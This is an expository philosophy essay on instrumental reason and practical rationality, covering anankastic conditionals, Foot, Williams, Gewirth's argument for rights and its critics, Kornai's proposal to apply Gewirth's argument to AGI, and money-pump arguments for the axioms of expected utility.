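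This gives the wrong result if you actually want salt, there is a salt shaker on the table, and you would rather not bother the waiter. The "if" clause limits us to worlds in which you want sugar, but the theory still ranks those worlds by your actual desires. In the best of them you reach for the salt, so the sentence about sugar comes out false. Yet it is clearly true, since asking the waiter is how you get sugar.

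One repair adds an unspoken purpose clause, so the advice to ask the waiter means to ask him *in order to get sugar*. Sæbø instead adds the content of the desire, that you get sugar, to the ideal used to rank the worlds. Janneke Huitink uses that content as the whole ideal, to deal with people whose desires conflict. On all three repairs, "ought" is relative to the end in the "if" clause, and the sentence doesn't imply that the end is good.

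Stephen Finlay builds a general theory of "ought" on this idea. In *Oughts and Ends* (2021), he starts from the predictive "ought", as in "the train ought to be here by now", which he explains in terms of probability. He treats an instrumental "ought" as a predictive one that follows an "in order that". Roughly, you ought to ask the waiter in order to get sugar if asking is more likely to result in sugar than any relevant alternative. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) also analyses the instrumental "ought" without any recommendation, but in terms of causes. Its example is Max, who is trying to evade arrest. It sounds wrong to say flatly that he ought to mingle with the crowd, but mingling would help cause his escape, and on this account the instrumental "ought" expresses that causal link.

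A sentence of this kind can therefore be true and useful without recommending anything. A detective can say that the poisoner ought to have used a larger dose without being on the poisoner's side. This also explains why people sometimes accept the premises but reject the conclusion. Dunaway and Silk imagine a diner who wants sugar in her soup, though it would make the soup taste terrible. Her friend can agree that she wants sugar, and that if she wants it she ought to ask the waiter, but still deny that she ought to ask. On Finlay's view, the friend isn't contradicting himself, because his denial concerns a more sensible end than getting sugar, such as her health.

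Dunaway and Silk doubt that the refusal shows anything special about "ought". In their example, someone arguing with Alice, a believer in trickle-down economics, tells her that if she accepts that theory, Joe the Plumber will be rich within five years. The speaker accepts that Alice believes the theory but doesn't expect Joe to be rich. The sentence contains no "ought" and no end, so neither an unspoken purpose clause nor a ranking by desires explains why he can decline to draw the conclusion. They suggest that in both cases the listener temporarily takes on the attitude in the "if" clause, a desire for sugar or a belief about economics, and judges the rest of the sentence from there. They don't fully explain why "If Dorothy wants sugar in her soup, she ought to ask the waiter" sounds fine, while the economic sentence sounds odd when it is about a third person. Chen and Hacquard, in *A pragmatic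 solution to anankastic conditionals*, also treat the puzzle as more general than these conditionals, and look for the answer in how people use such sentences rather than in a special meaning for "want".

Some philosophers explain the refusal by giving "ought" wide scope, so that the sugar sentence means you ought either to ask the waiter or to stop wanting sugar. Dunaway and Silk insist that this reading doesn't extend to "If you forget Jerry, then everyone is here", which a bank robber might say while noting Jerry's absence. He doesn't mean that it ought to be the case that either you remember Jerry or everyone is here. There may still be a requirement to take the means or give up the end, as Hill thought, but the way people use ordinary conditionals about ends and means doesn't show that there is one.

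### Foot on etiquette and morality

If an instrumental "ought" only states what an end requires, something else must explain why anyone has reason to act on it. A Humean answer is that the agent cares about the end. Philippa Foot applied this answer to morality in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972).

Foot begins with a case in which we think a traveller is going home and tell him that he should take a certain train. If we learn that he is going somewhere else, we withdraw the advice. But we don't withdraw a moral judgement such as "you ought not to cheat her" when we learn that the cheat doesn't care. Kant's followers conclude that moral requirements give everyone reason to act, regardless of what they want.

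But rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. Someone invited in the third person should reply in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is silly, yet people don't usually infer that he has reason to comply. So the fact that moral requirements apply regardless of a person's interests can't show that they give him reasons to act. Foot thinks defenders of morality have mistaken the firmness with which we teach moral rules for a further binding force. An amoralist who sees no reason to be just may be a villain without being irrational, because acting unjustly need not defeat any of his purposes.

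Foot denies that this makes moral people selfish or unreliable. Someone can care about the suffering of strangers or about justice for its own sake, she argues, and these concerns give that person reasons as good as any. She compares moral people to volunteers in an army who fight for liberty out of devotion to the cause. The fact that they could have lacked this devotion does not weaken it.

Foot's comparison with etiquette defeats one argument for moral authority, but morality might still differ from etiquette in some way that gives it authority. Foot later abandoned her 1972 view and grounded reasons in what is good for human beings as a species. Her 1972 account also treats a person who defeats his own purposes as irrational without asking why he is bound to promote them. She asks whether etiquette gives a reason to someone who doesn't care about it, and a critic could ask the same about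 the means-end principle.

### Williams on reasons and motivation

Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of the connection between reasons and motivation in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He starts from a rough version, on which an agent has a reason to do something if doing it would serve one of her desires. One of his corrections concerns a drinker who mistakes petrol for gin. Her belief would explain why she drank it, and drinking it wouldn't make her irrational, but Williams thinks it more natural to say that she only thinks she has a reason to drink it. A desire gives no reason for an action if the agent is wrong about what the action would achieve. An agent can also have a reason she doesn't know about, if some action that hasn't occurred to her would serve her desires.

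Williams includes loyalties, emotional dispositions, projects and ways of evaluating things in an agent's "motivational set", along with desires in the narrow sense. Deliberation can do more than identify what would cause a given result. A person might work out how to fit two projects into one week, decide what would make for an entertaining evening, or imagine an outcome vividly and find that he no longer wants it. An agent has an internal reason to do something if sound deliberation from his existing motivational set could lead him to do it.

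Williams also considers whether there could be external reasons, which wouldn't depend on the set at all. He discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family tells him that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life and has no motive that enlisting would serve. Williams argues that if something is a reason for an agent, it must be possible for him to act for that reason. So if Owen came to believe his family's claim, the belief would have to be able to move him. It would also have to move him because he had considered the matter rationally, since being bullied or charmed into enlisting wouldn't show that he had had a reason all along. But rational deliberation has to start from some motivation, and Owen has none that leads to the army. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons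 are either false or really mean something else, for instance that it would be better if Owen enlisted.

John McDowell later objected to the step about deliberation. Someone might come to appreciate a reason through upbringing or something like a conversion, without reasoning his way there from earlier motives, and it might have been a reason for him all along. Christine Korsgaard raised a different problem in 1986. Williams requires that a reason be able to move a rational agent. This excludes a reason to be just, say, only if reason can't lead every agent to justice, which Kantians dispute. If reason could lead every agent there, the reason to be just would be internal for everybody. Korsgaard's objection seems more serious for the question of what binds any agent, because it leaves Williams's condition in place and still allows the content claim to be true. To reject that claim, Williams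 also needs something like Hume's narrow view of what reason can do.

On Williams's account, the stamp collector has a reason to write even if it feels no inclination to. The madman also has a reason to press his button, which many people will count against the theory. Both reasons depend on a *sound* route from the desire to the action, and Williams doesn't derive its soundness from anything in the agent's motivational set. Finlay, who denies that there is any instrumental norm, would say that this soundness has no source.

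## Gewirth's argument from the conditions of action to rights (1978)

Korsgaard's objection to Williams leaves open the possibility that sound reasoning leads every agent to justice, whatever the agent wants at first. Alan Gewirth, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, had already argued that it does. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he tried to show that anyone who acts for any purpose must grant every other agent a right to freedom and well-being or contradict themselves. This is the most explicit attempt to derive the content claim from agency alone. If the argument works, the stamp collector can't consistently rob or cheat its rival, even though it cares only about stamps.

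### The six steps

Gewirth argues in the first person, from the point of view of whoever is acting. Suppose the collector finally writes its letter. Its reasoning should then go like this:

1. I am acting voluntarily for a purpose, completing my collection.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. Freedom and well-being are necessary for achieving any purpose.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
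5. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
6. So I must grant the same right to every agent with purposes.

To regard an action as "good" here, an agent only has to think it worth doing by his own criteria. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, a burglar regards breaking into a house as good in this sense. A glutton can regard another meal as good while knowing that it will harm him.

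Freedom means controlling one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice, so coercion, deception and addiction all reduce it. Well-being has three levels. The basic level covers what agents need to act at all, such as life, health and food. The second covers what keeps an agent's abilities undiminished, such as not being a victim of theft or broken promises. The third covers what extends those abilities, such as education and self-esteem. Gewirth thinks a mountaineer and a tomato grower both need freedom and well-being, even though they need different equipment.

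Gewirth argues for the right in step 5 by supposing that the collector denies having it. The collector would then be accepting that others may leave it without freedom and well-being, although it has just concluded that it must have them. Since it claims the right simply because it is an agent with purposes, it has to accept the same claim from its rival.

Gewirth calls the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of the people they affect as well as their own. It also requires them to help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, if helping wouldn't cause the agents a comparable loss.

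### What an agent must accept

Gewirth reports what the collector must judge, without asserting those judgements himself. He is trying to avoid the is-ought gap, which an argument that went straight from "agents need freedom" to "agents have a right to freedom" would run into. He calls his method "dialectically necessary". It is dialectical because, as in a Socratic dialogue, it draws out the consequences of someone's own judgements. It is necessary because it uses only judgements that no agent can avoid making, so it is meant to apply to every agent, as an argument that started from a love of stamps would not.

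Strictly speaking, Gewirth concludes that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, and it does not follow that they have any. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that this makes a practical difference. Gewirth's reason, which it quotes, is that what a rational agent ought to do is what he is justified in thinking he ought to do, and that this is what he logically must accept.

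But people can be justified in thinking they ought to do something and still be wrong. The woman who mistook petrol for gin may have been justified in thinking that she ought to mix a drink. Gewirth could reply that she made a mistake of fact, whereas his argument uses only judgements that every agent has to make. Yet a judgement could be unavoidable and still false. An error theorist could accept all six steps and conclude that every agent is committed to believing in rights that don't exist. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an agent who denies other people's rights is inconsistent. That would establish the content claim, with consistency as the standard, but not that anyone has reason to be consistent.

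### From needing to having a right

The right that the collector claims in step 5 is what Gewirth calls a "prudential" right, not yet a moral one. A prudential right is a justified claim that an agent bases on its own needs, not on the needs of the people it makes the claim to. The collector has concluded, for the sake of its stamps, that others ought not to interfere with its freedom and well-being.

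Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), sets out a similar argument and says that Gewirth's version fails for the same general reasons. He agrees that agents want freedom. Even someone who wants others to coerce him doesn't want them to frustrate that want. But he doubts that agents must regard their purposes as good. He thinks calling something good suggests that more than one agent could recognise it as good, and an agent can pursue a purpose without thinking that. Gewirth can avoid this objection by insisting on his weaker sense of "good", but that weakens the later steps of his argument. If "good" means only that the collector wants the stamps enough to act, a "necessary good" is only something it needs to get whatever it wants.

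Williams objects mainly to the claim to a right. Gewirth in effect has the collector choose whether to forbid or permit others to interfere with it. Since it can't sensibly permit interference, it must forbid it. Williams replies that the collector could also make no rule at all. If a country's laws don't mention an activity, people can usually assume it is permitted, but where there is no law, the absence of a rule neither permits nor forbids anything. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who says that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

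The objection is easiest to see when two agents need the same scarce thing. Suppose the collector and its rival are stuck in a mountain hut with enough food for one. Each needs the food for any purpose it might have, so by Gewirth's definition it is a necessary good for both. The collector can try to get the food and hope that the rival is slow, while recognizing that the rival has just as much reason to try. It doesn't have to think that the rival *ought* to hold back, any more than Fischer has to think that Botwinnik ought to let him win. So the collector can need the food and fight for it without contradicting itself when it claims no right to it.

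The case is also awkward for someone who accepts Gewirth's argument. In step 5 the collector must claim that the rival ought to leave it the food, and in step 6 it must accept that it ought to leave the food to the rival, so if both comply, neither eats. Gewirth could limit the right, as he limits the duty to help. But the collector needs the food just as much when the rival needs it too, so a right based only on the collector's needs would have no such limit.

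Williams also asks why the argument should stop at freedom. The collector needs freedom only because it wants to succeed in its projects. If that is enough to give it a right to freedom, the collector seems able to claim a right to succeed in those projects too, including a right to the dealer's last stamp.

### Beyleveld's defence

Deryck Beyleveld (1991), in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, reconstructed Gewirth's argument in detail and tested the published criticisms against his reconstruction. In a later paper, *Williams' False Dilemma*, he concedes that Williams's first objection defeats the argument Williams describes, but denies that this is Gewirth's argument. Beyleveld starts from something that every agent ought to do, rather than from something that every agent wants, as Williams does.

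Beyleveld gets this "ought" from the means-end principle. He thinks that an agent who rejects the principle fails to understand what it is to be an agent. This idea is close to constitutivism, the view that some norms bind agents because following or aiming at them is part of being an agent. Freedom and well-being are means to every purpose, so the collector ought to defend them unless it is willing to damage its ability to act. This gives Beyleveld an answer to the question about the last stamp, which the collector wants because of the purpose it has chosen. It ought to want freedom and well-being whatever its purpose is.

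The collector still has to get from "I ought to defend my freedom" to "My rival ought not to take it away." Gewirth's main argument for this step is that if an agent ought to do something by some standard, then by the same standard it ought to have the means to do it. The collector can't defend its freedom if the rival has taken it away, so the rival ought not to take it. Beyleveld explains that the rival ought to keep away so that the *collector* can achieve its purposes, and does not claim that keeping away would serve the rival's own.

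Read this way, the claim is true but too weak. It resembles the thin reading of Black's chess argument. A poisoner can say that, for him to escape, a witness ought to keep quiet. The witness can agree and still have no reason to keep quiet. Likewise, the collector needs its rival to stay out of the way, but the rival may have no reason to do so.

Beyleveld has a separate answer to the suggestion that the collector could make no rule, which he first gave in his 1991 book. He considers four positions that the collector could take on interference against its will:

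- Others have a duty to interfere.
- Others have a right to interfere.
- Others have a duty not to interfere.
- Others have neither a right to interfere nor a duty not to.

He argues that the first two would commit the collector to wanting the interference. The last is Williams's suggestion. Beyleveld objects that it leaves the collector free not to oppose interference, even though the means-end principle requires the collector to oppose it. He concludes that the collector must hold that others have a duty not to interfere.

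But even if a position doesn't itself require the collector to resist, it is compatible with another requirement that does. The rules of chess don't require a player to protect her queen, but she can know this and still think she ought to protect it if she wants to win. In the same way, the collector can think that its rival has no duty to leave it alone and still think that it ought to fight back for the sake of its own purposes.

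*Williams' False Dilemma* also contains a new argument to replace earlier ones that Beyleveld now finds "too elliptical". The collector must accept that, because it is an agent, its own will has supreme authority over what happens to its person. The rival must accept the same about itself, for the same reason. Beyleveld infers that the collector must recognise the rival's authority over the rival's person, and that interfering with the rival would deny that authority.

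One objection is that an earthquake could also stop the rival from defending its freedom. The collector would then stop thinking that the rival ought to defend it, because nobody ought to do the impossible. Beyleveld answers that interference is different because the collector wills it. By interfering, the collector would make what the rival ought to do depend on the collector's will, after accepting that it depends only on the rival's will.

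Beyleveld here confuses preventing someone from acting with claiming authority over her. A thief who locks a shopkeeper in her cellar stops her from calling the police, but he doesn't have to claim any say over whether she should. If the rival's authority just means that the rival's will settles what the rival ought to do, the collector can accept it and lock the rival up anyway. If it means that others must respect the rival's decisions, it already includes the right that Beyleveld is trying to derive. His defence therefore doesn't justify the step from need to right.

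### Whose needs give whom a reason

The final step, from a right for the collector to a right for everyone, holds if the earlier steps do, and Williams accepts it. If being an agent is enough to give the collector a right, then by the meaning of "enough" every agent has that right.

The collector might instead claim the right on narrower grounds, say because it owns the finest stamps. Gewirth replies that it would then have to admit that it would have no right without those stamps. But it would still be an agent without them, and he thinks he has shown that every agent must claim the right. The collector must therefore accept that being an agent is enough to have the right.

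This reply assumes that the collector already has a claim on other people. Suppose the argument has shown only that the collector's needs give it a reason to protect its own freedom. Let R(x, y) mean that x's needs give y a reason to protect x's freedom. The argument has then shown R(c, c), where c is the collector, and this generalises to R(x, x) for every agent x. It follows that the needs of the rival, r, give the rival a reason, R(r, r), but not that they give the collector one, R(r, c). "My needs are a reason for me" generalises only to "your needs are a reason for you", which both agents can accept while they go on competing.

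Williams points out that the collector can even give its rival advice. When we tell someone what he should do, we often take his perspective, as in "if I were you". If the collector takes its rival's perspective, it may conclude that the rival should interfere with it.

This exposes an ambiguity in Gewirth's idea of a prudential right. If the right only expresses what the collector needs from others, it is easy to see why the collector must claim it, but generalising the right gives no one a reason to respect anyone else's freedom. If the right does give others a reason to respect the collector's freedom, generalising it leads to morality, but the collector's needs don't show that it has such a right.

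*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) tries to bridge the gap by arguing that prudence requires an agent to identify with the role of an agent in general, which is meant to give it reasons both to claim the right and to recognise it in everyone else. Prudence may well require the collector to think beyond stamps, since it could lose interest in them and still need its freedom, but it would need that freedom for its own later purposes, not the rival's. Williams warns, in discussing Kantian arguments, that what a particular person should do as a rational agent may differ from what he should do if he were "a rational agent and no more". Beyleveld replies that no one can think of himself as a particular agent without also thinking of himself as an agent. That seems right, but the collector can see itself as one agent among many and still believe that each has reason to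 look after only itself.

### Kornai's proposal for artificial agents

András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes using Gewirth's argument to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) from threatening humanity. He defines AGIs as artificial agents with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality. He looks for limits that hold for all such agents, so that nobody has to predict what a particular one will want. For example, no AGI can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai hopes to prove Gewirth's principle in the same way.

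He turns to mathematics because he thinks no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. Comparing the danger from AGI with the natural risk of mass extinction, he estimates that an AGI able to destroy humanity could safely make no more than one error in 10^64 logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to only about twelve digits. Long mathematical proofs often contain errors too, so he wants a fairly simple proof that a computer can check.

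Kornai recognises that many philosophers reject Gewirth's argument. One of them, E. J. Bond, complained that it turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai welcomes this consequence, because more competent AGIs could then restrain less competent ones. He writes that if someone can show that the argument is free of errors, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for AGIs able to understand it. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, and Kornai counts freedom and well-being among them.

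The proposal assumes a good deal about these agents. They must act voluntarily for purposes and have some sense of a later time in which to carry out their intentions. Gewirth's argument must also apply to a single "I", and a loose coalition of AGIs might deny that it has one. The proposal also assumes that AGIs will recognise human beings as agents with purposes. Kornai worries about this because people have often denied others their rights by declaring them subhuman, and an AGI could do the same to all of humanity. Finally, AGIs must be unwilling to live with contradictions, though he admits that people do so all the time.

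The comparison with geometry fails at this last assumption. An agent can't square the circle, whatever it believes, but it can rob its rival even if a proof shows that robbery contradicts its own commitments. A flawless proof of Gewirth's principle would limit what an agent could consistently believe, but it would limit what the agent did only if the agent avoided inconsistency in practice.

Kornai hopes to deal with agents that refuse to be rational by proving a further theorem, that any system of logic stronger than the one used to prove Gewirth's principle would also prove the principle. He suggests that AGIs that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain an agent like Attila the Hun who was unmoved by the argument. He calls these ideas speculative. Even if he proved the theorem, it would show only that the strongest reasoners could derive the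 principle, and they might still ignore it.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes how David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller later carried out part of this programme by encoding Gewirth's argument in a formal logic. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), parts of the formal proof correspond directly to steps in Gewirth's argument, and automated tools can fill in further details. In *Safety without alignment* (2023), Kornai, Michael Bukatin and Zsolt Zombori treat this work as the formal check Kornai had called for, though they say much of their own proposal is still only a research plan.

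A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from given premises and definitions, but not that every agent must accept those premises. Williams and Beyleveld disagree about whether an agent that needs freedom must claim a right to it. A formal proof can show which premise connects the need to the right, but philosophers would still have to decide whether agents must accept it.

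## Whether having preferences commits an agent to consistency (the 1990s debate over choice theory)

Gewirth tried to show that agents contradict themselves unless they respect one another's rights. Choice theorists, who study how preferences relate to choices, require only that an agent's preferences be consistent with each other. Many followers of Hume think that inconsistent preferences are irrational, although no single preference can be irrational by itself. If they are right, at least one norm applies to the stamp collector simply because it has preferences.

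### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher. The options can include lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
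- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between them.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In its usual modern form, it states that if an agent's preferences meet the axioms, there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent ranks lottery X at least as high as lottery Y exactly when

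Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in X. Each sum is the lottery's expected utility. Suppose the collector is indifferent between a blue stamp for certain and a 60% chance of a red stamp. If we set the utility of the red stamp at 1 and of no stamp at 0, the blue stamp gets 0.6. The collector must then prefer the blue stamp to a 50% chance of the red one. It doesn't have to calculate anything, because the numbers only summarise how it ranks the options.

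The theorem describes agents that meet the axioms but gives no reason to meet them. It doesn't even show that agents that don't meet them do badly by their own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* emphasises that theorems of this kind don't mention dominated strategies, which leave an agent with something worse than it could have had. Anyone who thinks agents *ought* to meet the axioms needs another argument, and the best known is the money pump.

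### Three dollars poorer

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a story set in 1955. An academic is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), but she could instead become an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher title costs her only a little salary. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between those two is large.

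Suppose she starts with contract A, and the dean charges a dollar for each swap. She pays one dollar to exchange A for C, a second to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. She now holds the contract she began with and is three dollars poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

The argument takes this loss as proof that her preferences are irrational. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers have disputed both steps, from the preferences to the exploitation and from the exploitation to the irrationality. The story assumes a good deal about her:

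- She values money, and each of her preferences is strong enough to be worth a dollar.
- She considers each swap as if it were the only one.
- She cares about which contract she ends up with, not about how she got it.

The assumption about money is easy to relax, since the agent can give up anything it cares about instead. The dean could ask the collector for spare stamps. Gustafsson adds that someone who really prefers one thing to another should be willing to give up something, however small, to get the one they prefer.

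The assumption about single swaps is more serious. If the academic knows the dean's whole plan, she can work backwards. She would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave her with A and three dollars poorer. She would rather keep C, so she will refuse the second swap. Accepting the first will therefore leave her with C and a dollar poorer, which she prefers to keeping A, so she pays once and stops. If she doesn't know the plan, the dean can still take all her money, but losing money to someone who knows more than you do needn't be a sign of irrationality.

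### Maurice's holidays

In *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, Broome (1993) attacked the remaining assumption, that we can say what an agent's outcomes are before asking whether its preferences are consistent. His target was the "moderate" Humean, who thinks reason requires preferences to be consistent but requires no particular preferences.

Maurice can spend his holiday in Rome, in the mountains or at home. When offered two of these at a time, he chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over home because staying at home would be cowardly. So he seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home.

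Maurice can answer that we have counted two options as one, because staying at home is restful after turning down Rome but cowardly after turning down the mountains. If these are different outcomes, he prefers the restful stay to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the cowardly stay, which is not a cycle. Transitivity now requires him to prefer the restful stay to the cowardly one, and he may well do so. But nobody could offer him that choice, because each stay is defined by the alternative he rejected, so none of his choices could show that he lacks the preference.

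His defence sounds reasonable because cowardice is worth caring about, but the same method can defend any choices. If we may always include what an agent turned down in the description of what it got, no pattern of choices breaks transitivity. To prevent this, the moderate Humean has to say that some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference. Reason would then require agents to be indifferent to those differences, which would limit what they may care about. Hume allowed no such limits, so Broome concludes that a Humean can't be moderate.

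A Humean might try to let the agent's own concerns settle the matter. If Maurice doesn't care which trip he turned down, then home is a single outcome for him, his preferences form a cycle, and we can criticise him on his own terms. This gives transitivity some content. But Maurice can escape the criticism by starting to care which trip he turned down, and a Humean has no ground for telling him that he shouldn't.

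Both answers are awkward for the authority claim. If agents may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, they can make any choices and still comply, so the standard gives them no guidance. If they may not draw such fine distinctions, the standard's authority depends partly on facts about what is worth caring about, which an agent's preferences can't determine. The second answer also supports the content claim a little, but not much, since telling agents which differences to ignore doesn't give them any ends.

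The means-end principle is less vulnerable than transitivity to the redescription of outcomes, because redescribing them doesn't change what the stamp collector intends and believes. But we know these intentions and beliefs only because the example stipulates them. Someone who merely watched the collector could suppose that its end was to complete the collection without writing any letters.

### Paying in advance

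Gustafsson's book is the fullest recent defence of the axioms. To deal with foresight, it changes the order of the offers. The academic again starts with A and knows everything that will happen:

1. The dean offers to let her keep A for a dollar and to make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B, free of charge, and the dealing ends if she accepts.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to exchange A for C.

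She would accept the third offer, since she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and she prefers B, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first offer means getting B, and she prefers A even when it costs a dollar, so she pays the dollar, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Working backwards in this way usually assumes that an agent will trust herself to choose sensibly even after making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids this assumption by using problems in which the recommended choice ends the dealing at once, as paying the dean does here.

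The argument still needs two norms. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could keep for free. The second is that if a combination of preferences would force you to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, even if you never meet anyone who would exploit it. Gustafsson defends the second norm on the ground that whether you are rational cannot depend on luck. He does not claim that consistent preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects.

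That makes the argument hard to dismiss by pointing out that money pumps are rare, but it also limits what the argument can prove. The argument extends one norm of rationality to whole sets of preferences. If someone accepts that norm but asks why she should obey it, the argument gives her no reason. So it supports the standard claim at most.

The academic could also try to avoid exploitation by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. But when the third offer comes, she will prefer C to A, and Gustafsson thinks it irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. She might reply that she also prefers keeping to her plans. He answers that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and that the chance to avoid exploitation is by then a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally prefer, which a purely formal decision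 theory would not do.

He treats Maurice's case similarly. Two outcomes count as one exactly when reason requires indifference between them. Reason allows Maurice to care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that Rome was the alternative. "Home, having turned down Rome" therefore becomes "home, without being a coward", and someone could offer Maurice a choice between that and mountaineering. If he would choose mountaineering, his preferences really are cyclic and the money pump works on him. This is a good answer to Maurice, but it has the drawback that Broome identified.

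### Intransitive tastes and risky tickets

The original pump works only on cycles of strict preference. Suppose you can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in your coffee, or between two and three, and are indifferent in each case. But you can taste the difference between one and three, and prefer three. You violate transitivity, yet you wouldn't pay for every swap. In the paper that Mongin discusses, Gustafsson (2010) handled such cases by replacing the options with lotteries. A version in his book uses three gambles on the same draw:

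| | Red ball | White ball | Black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Gamble 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

Gamble 1 is just as good for you as Gamble 2 if the ball is red or white, and better if it is black, so you prefer Gamble 1. By the same reasoning, you prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, and the dean can charge you to keep your gamble.

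Gustafsson also constructs a money pump against people who violate independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because each option in the second pair is just a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first. Suppose such a person holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning an even chance of $3 million. If the ticket wins, she will be able to exchange the even chance for a certain $1 million, and she knows she would. So her ticket effectively gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Without the exchange, it would give her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which she prefers, so she will pay a little now to rule the exchange out. But she could have kept that chance for free by declining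 the exchange later.

For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however tiny, to get the second. An exploiter can get a fixed payment from someone with such preferences, but has to give an arbitrarily small change in the odds in return.

### Agents that can't compare

Completeness is the most contested of the axioms. Suppose the collector can't compare a rare Indian stamp with a rare Brazilian one. It doesn't prefer either, but it isn't indifferent, because if it were, a small tear in one stamp would settle the choice, and it doesn't. If it owns the Indian stamp, it might swap it for the Brazilian one, then swap that for the Indian stamp with a tear, and end up with something worse than it started with. But it was free to refuse either swap, so nothing forced it into the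 loss.

Gustafsson therefore needs a pump that leaves the collector no choice. His sequence starts from the Indian stamp and makes up to four offers:

1. Pay one dollar to keep it, with no more offers.
2. Pay two dollars to keep it, with no more offers.
3. Swap it for the Brazilian stamp.
4. Swap it for the Brazilian stamp with a tear.

To get a result, he adds a rule of precaution. Roughly, an agent should accept an offer if refusing could lead, through permissible choices, to something worse than accepting and could not lead to anything better. At the fourth offer, the collector may keep its stamp or take the torn one, so by the rule it should accept the undamaged Brazilian stamp at the third. At the second, it may pay two dollars or go on to get the Brazilian stamp. It should therefore pay one dollar at the first offer, since refusing might cost it two and can't lead to anything it likes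 better.

But the collector can refuse all four offers and keep the Indian stamp for free, without ever choosing an option it ranks below the available alternative. *There are no coherence theorems* defends incomplete preferences with a policy of this sort: an agent should never choose something it ranks below an option it has already turned down. An agent that knows it will follow this policy doesn't need to take precautions.

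Gustafsson replies that what is rational now can't depend on what the agent will choose later. He also thinks an agent can't be irrational for departing from a plan it has no preference for following. But the policy protects the collector as long as the collector will follow it, even if rationality doesn't require it, and following it never requires the collector to choose against its preferences. The case against incomplete preferences is therefore weaker than the case against cyclic ones. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, examine arguments that use a slight improvement to reveal a gap in someone's preferences, and conclude that such arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

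### Actions before preferences

Sergio Tenenbaum thinks the debate should start with what people are doing rather than with what they prefer at a given moment. He takes this approach in his book *Rational Powers in Action*, which *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023) summarises. Someone making a cake, for example, makes the batter because they are making a cake. On his account, the main principle of instrumental rationality connects the two actions, and the only consistency requirement is not to pursue incompatible ends.

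Tenenbaum begins his objection to decision theory with a subway passenger who spaces out on the way to work and never considers grading a paper, reading a book or changing seats. If any of these had greater utility, decision theory implies that the passenger was less than ideally rational. Tenenbaum thinks he did nothing irrational, since he was going to work and got there. Tenenbaum also argues that a theory of instrumental rationality should not tell agents what to care about, so it should allow them to have vague ends. For example, someone can want to read novels and do his job well without having a view on whether one more novel would make up for slightly worse work.

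Anyone who always follows her preferences can fail to achieve ends like these. Suppose a cook stops to listen to the radio while baking. One more second of listening never makes a difference to the cake, so at each moment she may prefer to go on listening. But if she always acts on that preference, she will never finish the cake. Tenenbaum concludes that she is permitted to stop even when she would prefer to listen a little longer, and that she must stop at some point, though not at any particular moment. She can therefore be irrational over the whole afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it.

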